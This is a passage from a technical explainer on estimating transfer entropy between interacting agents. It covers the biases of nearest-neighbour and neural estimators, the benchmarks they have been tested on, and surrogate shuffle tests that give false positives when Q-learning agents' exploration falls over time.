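The estimator also underestimates strong influence. If the target follows the source closely, the points lie along a thin line, but the estimator assumes that they fill a square around each point, so it underestimates how concentrated they are. *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) relates this to the boundary effect in density estimation, since almost every point on a thin line is near the edge of the region where data occur.

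The KSG estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), because the k − 1 points that are closer than ε in the joint space are also closer than ε in x and in y, so neither count can be below k − 1. For 1,000 points and k = 4, this limit is 5.65 nats. Suppose the source's position follows a normal distribution and the target copies it with a random error 10,000 times smaller than the position's standard deviation. The true mutual information is 9.2 nats, and for k = 4, the estimate can't reach that value with fewer than about 35,000 points.

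The ceiling for transfer entropy is lower. By the same reasoning, each moment can contribute at most ψ(n_z + 1) − ψ(k), where n_z is the number of other moments with a similar target past. With 40 such moments, the limit is 2.45 nats. The estimator is therefore especially likely to underestimate strong influence in rare situations.

*Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) corrects for this by fitting a tilted rectangle to each point's neighbours. The method uses the rectangle only if its volume is much smaller than that of the original region, because a rectangle fitted to a few random points is always somewhat smaller by chance. The correction assumes that the relationship is roughly linear near each point, a much weaker assumption than constant density.

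### Uneven sampling and discrete actions

Das and ten Wolde also warn about uneven sampling, for example in a system with two stable states. Two vehicles at a junction may spend most of the time waiting or driving steadily and only a moment deciding who goes first. One vehicle probably influences the other most in that moment, but samples from it are rare, so the fourth-nearest neighbour is far away and may be in one of the common states.

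Discrete actions cause a different problem. If both agents choose from a short list, many moments are identical, so the distance to the fourth-nearest neighbour is zero. No moment is closer than zero, so all the counts are zero, and every moment contributes ψ(4) − ψ(1) = 1.83 nats no matter what the agents do. Ver Steeg and Galstyan add random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to their data to break ties.

Many agents combine continuous and discrete variables, such as a steering angle and a decision to brake or not. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a nearest-neighbour estimator for this case. When the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, the estimator replaces k with the number of tied points and includes ties in the other counts. This makes its result close to the plug-in estimate when the data are purely discrete. The auditor still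 has to choose numbers for the discrete actions. Coding left, stay and right as 0, 1 and 2 makes left closer to stay than to right, which may be meaningless for the agent.

### A test against exact values

As described earlier, Das and ten Wolde tested the nearest-neighbour estimator against nearly exact values from path weight sampling. They also tested a Gaussian estimator, which assumes linear relationships and computes

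transfer entropy = ½ ln (variance of y given z / variance of y given x and z)

Their results, in nats per unit of time, were:

| Method | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Path weight sampling | 0.040 ± 0.001 | 0.042 ± 0.001 |
| Gaussian, long histories | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
| Nearest neighbour, long histories | 0.058 ± 0.001 | 0.023 ± 0.000 |
| Nearest neighbour, one step | 0.090 ± 0.034 | 0.026 ± 0.035 |

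The ranges are two standard deviations. The long-history nearest-neighbour estimates vary very little but have large errors. In the nonlinear model, the Gaussian estimator came closer to the true value, even though its central assumption is false there.

Most of the discrepancy in the linear model's one-step result, which looks like the worst in the table, comes from the quantity being estimated. Das and ten Wolde's formula for transfer entropy with one step of history gives 0.099, which is within the range of the estimate. The estimator was therefore roughly right in three dimensions, but one step of history leaves out much of what the target's past explains.

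Longer histories caused more trouble. The nonlinear model resembles a genetic switch with two stable states, and its relaxation time is 6,000 simulation steps. With five steps of history and every simulation step included, the estimated transfer entropy was negative, which the true value cannot be. The estimates stayed negative at other history lengths, even after Das and ten Wolde extrapolated them to an infinite record. The likely cause is that the system hardly changes from one step to the next, so successive samples are strongly dependent.

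Keeping only every 50th step made the estimates positive, but they kept changing as the history grew. Keeping only every 100th step made them settle at about half the exact value. An auditor without the exact value would probably have accepted this result, since it was positive, had little scatter and no longer depended on the history length. The estimates missed some of the influence because thinning a record removes immediate responses, as the previous section noted.

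The test was demanding because it combined tiny time steps and long memories with relatively little data for the long histories. Agents that act once a second in a game may change much more between steps. Still, Das and ten Wolde searched extensively for good settings. They also cite an argument that the estimate depends so heavily on these settings that its size may be no more reliable than the finding of whether it is zero.

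### Convergence

Gao, Oh and Viswanath proved that the KSG estimator is consistent, meaning that its error shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows. They also proved a limit on how slowly the error shrinks. Their proof assumes independent samples from a joint density, so it does not directly cover neighbouring steps of a trajectory or exact ties.

Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli (2023) report in *Causal Feature Selection via Transfer Entropy* that guarantees for nearest-neighbour estimators of conditional mutual information usually cover only this long-run behaviour, and they describe the finite-sample case as largely an open problem. No estimator can be good for every distribution, as Holmes and Nemenman point out, so any guarantee has to assume something about how smooth the data's density is.

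For their own analysis, Bonetti and colleagues use a kernel estimator, which estimates the density first and has a known error bound. For n samples in d dimensions, the part of the bound due to bias shrinks as

n^(−β/(β + d))

where β measures how smooth the density is and is at most 1. In the smoothest case, halving this part takes 2^(d + 1) times as many samples. That is 16 times as many for three dimensions, 256 for seven and 4,096 for eleven. The constants in the bound also grow exponentially with dimension. These figures are for a different estimator and a worst case, but the nearest-neighbour method faces the same difficulty, because its regions also have to shrink in every direction at once.

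### When to use it

The method suits two agents with one or two continuous variables each, a history of one or two steps, and several thousand nearly independent time points. The dependence between the agents should be noisy rather than almost exact. Two drones that adjust their speeds to each other once a second might meet these conditions over a few hours of flight. If the agents' responses are close to linear, the Gaussian estimator is faster and probably more accurate.

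The best check is to test the estimator on simulated data with a known answer. The auditor can generate Gaussian variables with the same number of dimensions and record length as the real data and similar correlations, calculate the true transfer entropy from the Gaussian formula, and compare it with the estimate. This can reveal bias from high dimension or strong dependence, but checking for bias when the system has two stable states requires a separate simulation.

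Comparisons between pairs of agents need equal sample sizes, because the estimator's bias depends on the number of points. Ver Steeg and Galstyan computed every estimate from random subsets of 100 exchanges and averaged the results. This keeps a pair from ranking higher just because it has a longer record, but the bias can still differ between pairs because it also depends on how strongly the two agents are linked.

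JIDT is the main general-purpose toolkit. It implements the KSG and conditional estimators, and users can call it from Python or MATLAB. Das and ten Wolde used it for their 2025 comparison. Bonetti and colleagues used Tigramite, a Python library that finds causal links in time series and includes a test based on the conditional estimator. Wollstadt and colleagues' method for repeated runs is part of TRENTOOL, an older MATLAB toolbox for brain recordings.

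## How do neural estimators work, and how much data do they need?

Nearest-neighbour estimators work poorly when agents have many continuous variables, because few recorded moments are then close to each other. A neural estimator instead trains a network, which can learn to ignore variables that make no difference. Most neural estimators of transfer entropy use variational bounds, differences of cross-entropies, or diffusion models. Each approach trains its network on a different objective, which affects whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

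### Variational bounds

Mutual information is the KL divergence between p, the distribution of real pairs of source and target actions, and q, the distribution of pairs that combine actions from unrelated steps. An auditor can produce pairs of the second kind by shuffling the record. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, every bounded function f of a pair satisfies

D(p‖q) ≥ (average of f over p) − ln (average of eᶠ over q)

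Researchers call f the critic. The right-hand side is large when f is high for real pairs and low for shuffled ones. It equals the KL divergence when f is ln(p/q), and no other critic gives a higher value.

For the target that copies nine times in ten, matching actions are 1.8 times as common among real pairs as among shuffled ones, and mismatches are 0.2 times as common. The best critic therefore assigns ln 1.8 = 0.59 to a match and ln 0.2 = −1.61 to a mismatch. Its average over real pairs is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37. The average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, so its logarithm is zero. The bound is therefore 0.37 nats, the true value. A cruder critic that assigns 1 to a match and 0 to a mismatch gives only 0.28 nats.

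MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a neural network as the critic and trains it to make the right-hand side as large as possible. With true averages, an imperfect critic can only make the estimate too low, but MINE has to use sample averages, which can make it too high. For example, a flexible network could memorize the training data and assign 100 to every real pair and 0 to every shuffled one. The estimate would then be 100 nats, even for agents that ignore each other.

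Evaluating the critic on new data removes this error, but the average of eᶠ can still depend heavily on pairs that are too rare to appear in the sample. Even with the best critic, the number of shuffled pairs needed to estimate this average grows at least as fast as eᴵ, where I is the true mutual information. This hardly matters for the copying target, where 1,000 new pairs give a standard error of about 0.03 nats. When I is 10 nats, the standard error of the average is larger than the average itself unless the sample has more than 20,000 pairs.

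To get transfer entropy from MINE, the auditor has to estimate the mutual information between the target's next step and the pasts of both agents, then subtract an estimate of the mutual information between the target's next step and the target's own past.

Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024), in *TREET*, also use a difference. Their critics are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which can take in a long history at once. They compare the target's next step with a reference distribution r that is easy to sample, such as a uniform distribution over the range of the data:

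transfer entropy = D(next step given both pasts ‖ r) − D(next step given own past ‖ r)

A separate critic estimates each term. Each estimate is a lower bound on its term, but the difference between the estimates is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the transfer entropy. Suppose the true terms are 1.4 and 1.0 nats, so the transfer entropy is 0.4. If the critics estimate 1.3 and 0.7, the difference is 0.6, which is too high. If they estimate 0.8 and 0.9, it is −0.1, although transfer entropy can't be negative. As with the predictive gain, the result is more likely to be too low when data are scarce.

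Luxembourg and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true value as the record grows if the probabilities governing the agents' joint behaviour stay constant, but the proof does not establish how long the record has to be. They tested the method on noisy communication channels whose capacity is known. A second network generated the source's signal and learned to maximize the estimated transfer entropy, much as an agent with an influence reward would. The estimates came close to the known capacities, with larger errors for higher-dimensional signals.

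### The logarithmic limit

Variational bounds are popular partly because a lower bound sounds like a safe thing to report. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a guaranteed lower bound can never be large. Suppose a procedure takes N independent samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99, whatever distribution the samples come from. Then for any distribution, and for N of at least 50, the number it returns is at most

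2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96. With 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 23.4 nats.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. If 10,000 recorded messages are all different, they could have come from an unlimited supply of messages or from a pool of a few billion, since repeats would be unlikely in either case. A pool that size has an entropy of at most about 22 nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A procedure that has to be right in both cases therefore can't give a value above about 22 nats.

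They prove that the ceiling on a high-confidence lower bound for KL divergence falls to ln N when the investigator knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. With 10,000 samples, this is 9.2 nats. The proof replaces q with a mixture that draws from p once in N times on average. The KL divergence between p and this mixture is at most ln N. But there is at least a one-quarter chance that N samples from the mixture include no draws from p, in which case the investigator can't tell it from q. They also identify an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

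Neither ceiling matters for a target with five actions, because the influence on it cannot exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats per step. The ceiling for mutual information is already 12.8 nats with 50 samples.

The ceilings can matter for continuous behaviour, such as the nearly exact copying in the previous section, where the mutual information was 9.2 nats. They matter even more for text. McAllester and Stratos estimated the mutual information between pairs of related news articles at 120 bits, or 83 nats. An investigator would need about 10¹⁷ pairs to guarantee a lower bound that high.

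The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every distribution. An estimator can still be accurate for large values, but it must either make assumptions about the data or give up that guarantee.

### Small effects

With few actions, the practical difficulty is that influence is often weak. Suppose the true influence is 0.02 nats per step and the auditor has two perfect models of the target, one that uses the source's past and one that doesn't. The predictive gain is the average difference between the two models' log probabilities. When the influence I is weak, the standard error of this gain over N steps is roughly √(2I/N). That is 0.006 nats with 1,000 steps and 0.002 with 10,000, so perfect models would detect the influence easily.

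Learning those models takes more data. With five actions, one step of history and 1,000 training steps, the plug-in estimate is about 0.04 nats too high, as calculated earlier. If the auditor tests the same fitted probabilities on new steps, the expected gain is about that much too low. An influence of 0.02 nats would appear as about 0.06 on the training data and −0.02 on new data. Reducing the error to a tenth of the influence would take about 20,000 training steps. A neural network may need fewer, because it can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

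### Differences of cross-entropies

McAllester and Stratos recommend training two predictors of the target, one with the source's data and one without, and taking the difference between their cross-entropy losses. This difference is again the predictive gain, and errors in either model can make it too high or too low.

The method gives no guaranteed bound on influence, but it is much more stable than a variational bound because it does not require the average of an exponential. They compared the two on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables, with 3,000 training steps and 128 new samples at each step:

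| True mutual information (nats) | MINE | Difference of cross-entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 18.4 | 9.4 | 18.4 |
| 106.3 | 34.6 | 104.2 |

The comparison somewhat favours the second method because its predictors correctly assumed normal distributions, but predictors that assumed a slightly wrong shape did about as well. The researchers also tuned every method's settings using the true answer, which an auditor can't do.

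On shuffled pairs of articles, the same approach gave −2.4 bits. The true value is zero, so the estimate is uncertain by at least a couple of bits. An error of 2.4 bits is small next to 120 bits, but it is more than the largest possible influence on a target with five actions, which is 2.3 bits.

*Estimating transfer entropy under long ranged dependencies* (2022) brought this approach to transfer entropy. It argues that nearest-neighbour methods can fail when a noisy influence extends over a long history, because they must estimate entropies in many dimensions. A predictor only has to learn the distribution of the target's next step. *AGM-TE* (Kornai, Silva and Nikolaou, 2025) also compares two forecasting models. In the paper's benchmark of more than 100 tasks, the method was more accurate than earlier estimators and needed less data. It can also condition on other agents, which helps when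 a third agent affects both the source and the target.

One way to handle a continuous target is to divide its values into bins, so that the predictor becomes a classifier, but this discards information and usually lowers the estimate. Another is to assume a family of distributions for the next step, as AGM-TE does, but more data can't correct the error if that family is wrong. Neither problem arises for an agent that chooses from a short list of actions, because the classifier can predict the actions directly.

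### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, need neither bins nor a fixed family of distributions. During training, the method adds random noise to the target's next value, in amounts ranging from almost none to so much that the original value is lost. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy value. Its predictions can be used to calculate the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density. The score shows which way the density rises and how steeply.

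TENDE, the method of Galeano Muñoz and colleagues, calculates two scores for the target's next step, one given both agents' pasts and one given only the target's past. It then takes a weighted sum of the squared difference between the scores over all noise levels. Apart from a negligible remainder, this sum equals the KL divergence between the next step's distributions under the two conditions. Averaging the sum over the record gives the transfer entropy.

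For example, suppose the target's next value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and knowing the source's past shifts its mean by 0.5. Without noise, the two scores differ by 0.5 everywhere. The difference shrinks towards zero as the method adds noise. The weighted total of the squared differences is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats, which equals the KL divergence between the two normal distributions.

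One network learns both scores, using the kind of masking described earlier, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. If e is the difference between the errors in the two scores, the estimate is off by the weighted average of

e² + 2e × (true difference between the scores)

When there is no influence, the true difference is zero and only e² remains, so the estimate can only be too high. When there is influence, the second term also matters, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also describe versions that subtract one squared comparison from another. These versions can give negative estimates, but they may accumulate more error.

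### The TENDE benchmark

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested TENDE on two simulated systems with known transfer entropy. In the linear system, the source adds a fixed multiple of its last value to the target's next one. In the other, which they call the joint system, the target responds to the source only when its own last value is at or above a threshold λ. Its next value then has a correlation ρ with the source's last value. Otherwise its next value is pure noise. The transfer entropy is

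−½ (1 − Φ(λ)) ln(1 − ρ²)

where Φ(λ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below λ. With a threshold of 0 and a correlation of 0.9, the target responds half the time, and the formula gives −½ × 0.5 × ln 0.19 = 0.415 nats. This matches the true value of 0.4152 in the paper's results. The paper's description of the set-up gives a threshold of 0.5, which would make the value 0.256, so it has probably swapped the settings of the two systems.

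The researchers tested records of 500 to 10,000 steps and averaged each result over five seeds, generating new data and training a new network for each seed. TENDE's estimates approached the true values as the records got longer.

A harder test added variables containing only noise, which leave the true transfer entropy unchanged. The table gives the average estimates, in nats, from 10,000 steps when each agent had about 35 such variables:

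| Method | Linear, true value 0 | Linear, true value 0.13 | Joint, true value 0 | Joint, true value 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENDE, direct version | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| AGM-TE | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TREET | −3.02 | −1.53 | −2.60 | −3.52 |

TENDE was the most accurate method for the strong influence in the joint system, but its estimate of the weaker influence in the linear system was nearly twice the true value. MINE came closest for that weaker influence, with an estimate of about half the true value. TENDE and AGM-TE also gave positive estimates where there was no influence. AGM-TE's estimate of 0.12 nats for an absent influence is almost as large as the real influence in the opposite direction. This kind of error arises in a difference of cross-entropies when the baseline predicts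 worse than the full model, or when the evaluation reuses the training data.

TREET's estimates were far outside the possible range, and their scatter across seeds was 0.9 to 2.6 nats. All the methods ran with their default settings, so TREET might do much better with tuning, but an auditor who doesn't know the true value would find it hard to tune.

In another test, the researchers combined 35 independent copies of the joint system, for a total transfer entropy of 14.5 nats. With 10,000 steps, TENDE's direct version estimated 6.9 nats, AGM-TE 6.8 and MINE 0.9. With 50,000 steps, TENDE rose to 10.9 and MINE to 1.2, while AGM-TE fell slightly to 6.5. TENDE's false estimate of influence in the opposite direction also fell, from 0.05 to 0.01 nats. The family of distributions that AGM-TE assumes probably fits this system badly, in which case more data would not help. MINE's low estimates are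 unsurprising because even a perfect critic would need about two million samples to estimate the average in MINE's formula with any reliability.

### One fit for every history length

TENDE needs a new network for every combination of history lengths. *ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network by hiding a random amount of each agent's history in every training example. The network also receives the position in the record, so its predictions can change over time. After training, the auditor can estimate the transfer entropy at any point in the record, for any history lengths up to the maximum used in training.

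Extending the source's history from k − 1 to k steps increases transfer entropy by the amount of information that the source's state k steps back adds about the target, beyond what its more recent states provide. A peak in this increase at k = 3 suggests that the target responds to the source after a delay of three steps. The increase is very noisy if separate networks estimate the two transfer entropies. In tests by Andrews and colleagues, the errors of estimates for consecutive values of k had a correlation of 0.05 for TENDE and 0.72 for ATEMPO, so ATEMPO's errors largely cancelled when one estimate was subtracted from the other. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.026 nats for TENDE and 0.008 nats for ATEMPO.

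This calculation assigns shared information to the most recent step, which can mislead when the source changes slowly. Suppose the source repeats its last action, A or B, 95% of the time, and the target copies the source's action from two steps earlier 90% of the time. If the auditor leaves out the target's history, 0.29 of the 0.37 nats appear at a delay of one step, although the target responds after two.

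Across seven synthetic systems with known transfer entropy, the average relative errors were:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| ATEMPO | 8.3% |
| MINE | 11.9% |
| TENDE | 16.3% |
| Binned difference of cross-entropies | 32.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 56.0% |

ATEMPO was the most accurate method on only two of the seven systems, but its average error was at most 13.4% on every system. The nearest-neighbour estimator did well on the two simplest systems, with errors of 6.7% and 2.1%, and failed on the others. It missed 93% of the influence in a linear system when a few irrelevant variables were added to the source.

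The direction of the errors fits the theory. MINE's estimates, which were computed as a difference of two bounds, ranged from 27% too low to 9% too high. The binned method's estimates were too low on every system. ATEMPO's were slightly too high on linear systems and about 9% to 13% too low on nonlinear ones. All seven systems had an influence of at least 0.128 nats in the direction tested, so the percentages don't measure how often a method reports influence where there is none.

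In another experiment, Andrews and colleagues paired a signal with written descriptions of what it was about to do and recorded 2,048 steps. ATEMPO estimated 0.52 nats of influence from the correct descriptions. It also estimated 0.14 nats from irrelevant text and 0.15 nats from the correct text in shuffled order, although neither could help predict the signal. Someone auditing conversations between agents could easily mistake 0.15 nats for a real but modest influence.

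### How accuracy depends on the length of the record

ATEMPO identified the correct delay in 98% of tests on synthetic systems, but MINE reached 97% and the nearest-neighbour estimator 91%. Finding the delay is easier than measuring influence because it only requires the estimate to be highest at the correct delay.

The methods differed more on short records. Andrews and colleagues simulated three systems in which the delay changed from two steps to five halfway through 8,000 steps. They divided each record into windows and fitted every method separately to each window. The table gives the share of windows in which the method chose the correct delay out of eight:

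| Steps per window | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| MINE | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| TENDE | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| ATEMPO, fitted to each window | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Guessing would be right about 13% of the time, so the diffusion methods learned nothing useful from 250 steps. With one variable per agent, the nearest-neighbour estimator was clearly better until the windows reached about 1,000 steps.

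When ATEMPO instead trained once on all 8,000 steps, with the position in the record as an input, it chose the correct delay in every window, but it still needed the whole record. The method also relies on one network to represent how behaviour changes over time, which may be harder when the change is gradual, as it may be for agents that are still learning. In a system whose delay drifted slowly, ATEMPO chose the correct delay in six of eight windows, while the nearest-neighbour estimator did so in all eight.

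If the source and target have one or two variables each, a few thousand steps may therefore be enough to estimate a strong influence. With dozens of irrelevant variables, the best methods still had errors of 0.05 to 0.12 nats after 10,000 steps, which is larger than many real influences between agents.

These figures come from researchers testing their own methods, mostly on simple equations with roughly normal noise. The experiments on TREET, TENDE and ATEMPO also include communication channels, breathing and heart rate, brain recordings and weather, but no agents that choose actions in response to each other. Results on real data are hard to interpret because the correct answer is unknown. In one weather-forecasting test, inputs selected by ATEMPO reduced the forecasting error by 6.1% compared with the usual inputs, but randomly selected inputs reduced it by 3.0%.

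### Using a neural estimator

A difference of cross-entropies is usually the best choice for agents with few possible actions, because the networks can predict the actions directly and a negative result means that the models are poor. Diffusion methods suit continuous behaviour with many variables. Andrews and colleagues had to add a little random noise to a signal with only four possible values before they could use ATEMPO on it.

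The auditor should evaluate the networks on data not used in training. Andrews and colleagues note that cross-entropy on the training data is too low and would inflate the transfer entropy. Holding out entire runs is best, because neighbouring steps share most of their histories and a random split of steps would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set. The auditor also needs a separate set of runs for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.

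Held-out data do not solve the problem for TENDE's direct version, because the squared difference it uses can't be negative even on new data. An alternative is to measure how much better the network predicts the added noise when it receives the source's past. This improvement equals the usual estimate if the predictions are perfect and the weights are the same. Unlike the squared difference, it can be negative when the network has learned a false pattern.

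Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. If only the network's starting values change, the spread doesn't include the uncertainty from having a single record. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues generated new data for every seed, so their spread includes both the uncertainty from training and the uncertainty from the data, but an auditor with one record can't do that. Results can also agree across seeds and still be biased. In the joint system, AGM-TE's false influence of 0.11 nats varied by only about 0.01 between seeds.

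Running a neural estimator repeatedly can take a long time. TENDE takes about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to estimate both directions for one pair of variables over 10,000 steps. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a single choice of history lengths would take 15 hours, or 75 hours with five seeds.

As with nearest-neighbour estimators, the most informative check is to run the method on data whose true transfer entropy is known. In a simulation, the auditor can replace the target with a scripted one and keep the same number of variables, actions and steps. Suppose the source picks at random among five actions, and the target copies the source's last action in a fixed share of steps and otherwise picks at random. The true transfer entropy is zero if the target never copies, 0.018 nats if it copies in 10% of steps and 0.069 nats if it copies in 20%. If the estimates for no copying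 and 10% copying overlap across repeated runs, the method can't reliably detect an influence of 0.018 nats in a record of that length.

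## How can an estimate be tested against the absence of influence?

Many estimators give positive values even for agents that ignore each other, so an estimate above zero does not show that one agent influences another. In a surrogate test, the auditor repeatedly alters the record to remove any link between source and target, and applies the same estimator to each altered version, called a surrogate. If the original estimate is larger than nearly all the surrogate estimates, the auditor concludes that the agents are linked. That conclusion is safe only if the alteration removes the link and nothing else.

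### The test step by step

For two agents that choose from a short list of actions, the most common version has five steps:

1. Estimate the transfer entropy from the source to the target.
2. Shuffle the source's actions into a random order and leave the target's record unchanged.
3. Estimate the transfer entropy again, with the same estimator and settings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, for instance 200 times.
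5. Count the surrogate estimates that are at least as large as the original, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of surrogates)

The added 1 counts the original order, which is one of the possible orders. Wollstadt and colleagues leave out the 1, so their p-value can be zero.

Suppose the auditor reports a link whenever p is at most 0.05. With 200 surrogates, the auditor then reports a link if no more than nine surrogate estimates match or exceed the original, since 10/201 is about 0.0498. If all orders of the source's actions are equally likely, the test has a false-positive rate of at most 4.98%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, so an auditor who needs a threshold below that, for example when testing many pairs, needs more surrogates.

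The surrogate estimates contain the same plug-in bias as the original, so the auditor does not have to correct for it. In the earlier example of two agents with five actions, where the bias over 1,000 steps is 0.04 nats, if there is no influence, 95% of the estimates are below about 0.051 nats. The test detects a true influence of 0.02 nats in roughly 85% of records, although this influence is half as large as the bias.

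### What each kind of shuffle assumes

A full shuffle tests the hypothesis that the source's actions were equally likely to occur in any order, whatever the target did. Besides the absence of influence, this hypothesis requires the source to have no memory and its behaviour to stay the same over time.

*Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) notes that full shuffling destroys a series' dependence on its own past. It cites an earlier test of Granger causality, a linear counterpart of transfer entropy, that produced too many false positives for this reason. If the auditor measures the mutual information over 1,000 steps between the simultaneous actions of the two unrelated agents that repeat their last action 95% of the time, a full shuffle makes about half of such pairs look linked.

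In a circular shift, the auditor cuts the source's record at a random point and moves the first part to the end, which preserves the source's own pattern. The hypothesis is now that the two records would be related in the same way at any offset. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) points out that the test is valid only if shifting leaves the probabilities unchanged when there is no link. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay constant over time.

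Small shifts are a problem when behaviour changes slowly, because they leave the records almost aligned. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found that short brain recordings allowed too few shifts large enough to avoid this. For the agents that repeat their previous action 95% of the time, the correlation between an agent's actions 20 steps apart is 0.12, so a record of 1,000 steps provides about 50 nearly independent shifts.

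A third option is to divide the record into blocks of time and shuffle the source's actions only within each block. This tests the hypothesis that the order of the source's actions within a block is unrelated to the target. The surrogate data keep the changes from one block to the next, so those changes cannot make the estimate from the original data differ from the surrogate estimates.

### Agents that never met

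Papadopoulos and Psannis tested these constructions in two games with agents whose true influence on each other was zero. In a public goods game, each agent chooses whether to cooperate and then sees only how many agents cooperated in the previous round. In a congestion game, agents move along a corridor, and their payoff depends on how many arrive together. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

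For each of 100 random seeds, they trained six separate runs of 12,000 rounds. They then formed 20 pairs, taking the source from one run and the target from another. The agents in a pair had never shared a game, so every link that the test found among the 2,000 pairs per game was a false positive. They estimated transfer entropy with one step of history and used 200 surrogates per pair, so the false-positive rate should have been 4.98%. The actual rates were:

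| Test | Public goods | Congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle, all rounds | 100% | 99.95% |
| Circular shift, all rounds | 100% | 98.2% |
| Full shuffle, last 4,000 rounds only | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Conditioning on training time, all rounds | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle within 32 blocks, all rounds | 5.25% | 5.50% |

When shuffling across all rounds, the test almost always found influence between unconnected agents. Excluding the first 8,000 rounds, in which the agents were still reducing their exploration, fixed this in the public goods game but not in the congestion game. Shuffling within blocks of 375 rounds brought the rate of false positives close to 4.98% in both games without discarding any data.

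The longer record does not explain the difference. Papadopoulos and Psannis also ran the full-shuffle test on three windows of 4,000 rounds each. In the public goods game, the rate was 99.5% in the first window, 6.6% in the second and 3.05% in the third.

The 3.05% is below the expected rate because agents that had finished exploring cooperated in only about 1% of rounds, or about 40 times in 4,000 rounds. With so few cooperative actions, many surrogate estimates tie with the original. Random sequences with the same frequencies and no trend gave a rate of 2.65%.

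### How falling exploration imitates influence

Reinforcement learners usually try many random actions at first and fewer later. In these games, the probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.02 by round 7,823. Two agents trained separately therefore both change their behaviour over time.

Suppose each agent cooperates half the time during the first quarter of the record and 1% of the time afterwards. If the source has just cooperated, the record is probably still in its first quarter, so the target is more likely than usual to cooperate. Over the whole record, the transfer entropy with one step of history is 0.041 nats, even though the agents never interact. Conditioning on the target's last action does not prevent this, because defection is common in both periods, so one defection does not reveal the current period.

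After a full shuffle, the source's action no longer indicates the period. In a record of 1,000 steps, the surrogate estimates then average about 0.001 nats, all from plug-in bias, and the original estimate is far above them. If the auditor instead shuffles the first quarter and the rest separately, the surrogates also have a transfer entropy of 0.041 nats, and the original estimate is no longer unusual among them.

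As Papadopoulos and Psannis point out, the full-shuffle test is statistically correct here, because the source's actions do help predict the target's when the auditor pools all rounds. The mistake is to interpret this predictive value as influence.

Several of their experiments support this explanation. In random sequences generated without any agents or game, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs when the frequency of an action declined over time, and 5.8% when the frequency was constant at the same overall average. Keeping the agents' exploration rate constant reduced the false-positive rate from 100% to 23.5%. The remaining false positives probably occur because learning itself also changes behaviour.

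False positives occur even when the agents change in different ways, so varying the training schedule between agents does not prevent them. The false-positive rate stayed at 100% when the agents' exploration rates declined at different speeds, and also when they started at different values. In the random sequences, the test also flagged every pair in which one frequency rose while the other fell.

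### Remedies that do not help

A circular shift keeps the source's decline in exploration intact but moves it to a different part of the record, where it no longer coincides with the target's. In the example above, the two exploratory periods do not overlap at all after half of the possible shifts, and the transfer entropy falls from 0.041 to about 0.007 nats. Only shifts close to zero give values near the original, so the original still ranks near the top.

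Ignoring small estimates does not work either. The false positives in the public goods game had a median of 0.012 bits and a maximum of 0.018 bits. Papadopoulos and Psannis compared them with real links in the same run, where agents affected each other through the number of cooperators. A cutoff high enough to remove all the false positives would also have removed 21.7% of the 600 real links, while excluding the early rounds missed only 7.

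They also tried conditioning on the actions of an agent from another run, expecting those actions to reflect the shared trend. All 2,000 pairs still appeared linked, because a single action by a third agent is too weak an indication of how far training has progressed.

Conditioning on training time works better. The auditor adds the block number to the target's past in the transfer entropy formula, so that each comparison uses only rounds from the same block. The auditor also shuffles within blocks. In the congestion game, however, both changes together gave a false-positive rate of 8.55%, while changing only the shuffle gave 5.50%.

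Another common way to remove a trend is to analyse the change from each step to the next. This gave a rate of 5.0% in 200 pairs from the public goods game. But it measures how changes in one agent's actions predict changes in the other's, which is a different quantity.

### Where the within-block test fails

The public goods runs in the table each had one learning agent and one that always defected. When Papadopoulos and Psannis used four learning agents, every remedy gave too many false positives: 8.20% for excluding the early rounds, 9.80% for shuffling within blocks and 20.25% for conditioning on training time. The congestion runs already had four learning agents, so much of the apparent difference between the games came from the number of learning agents.

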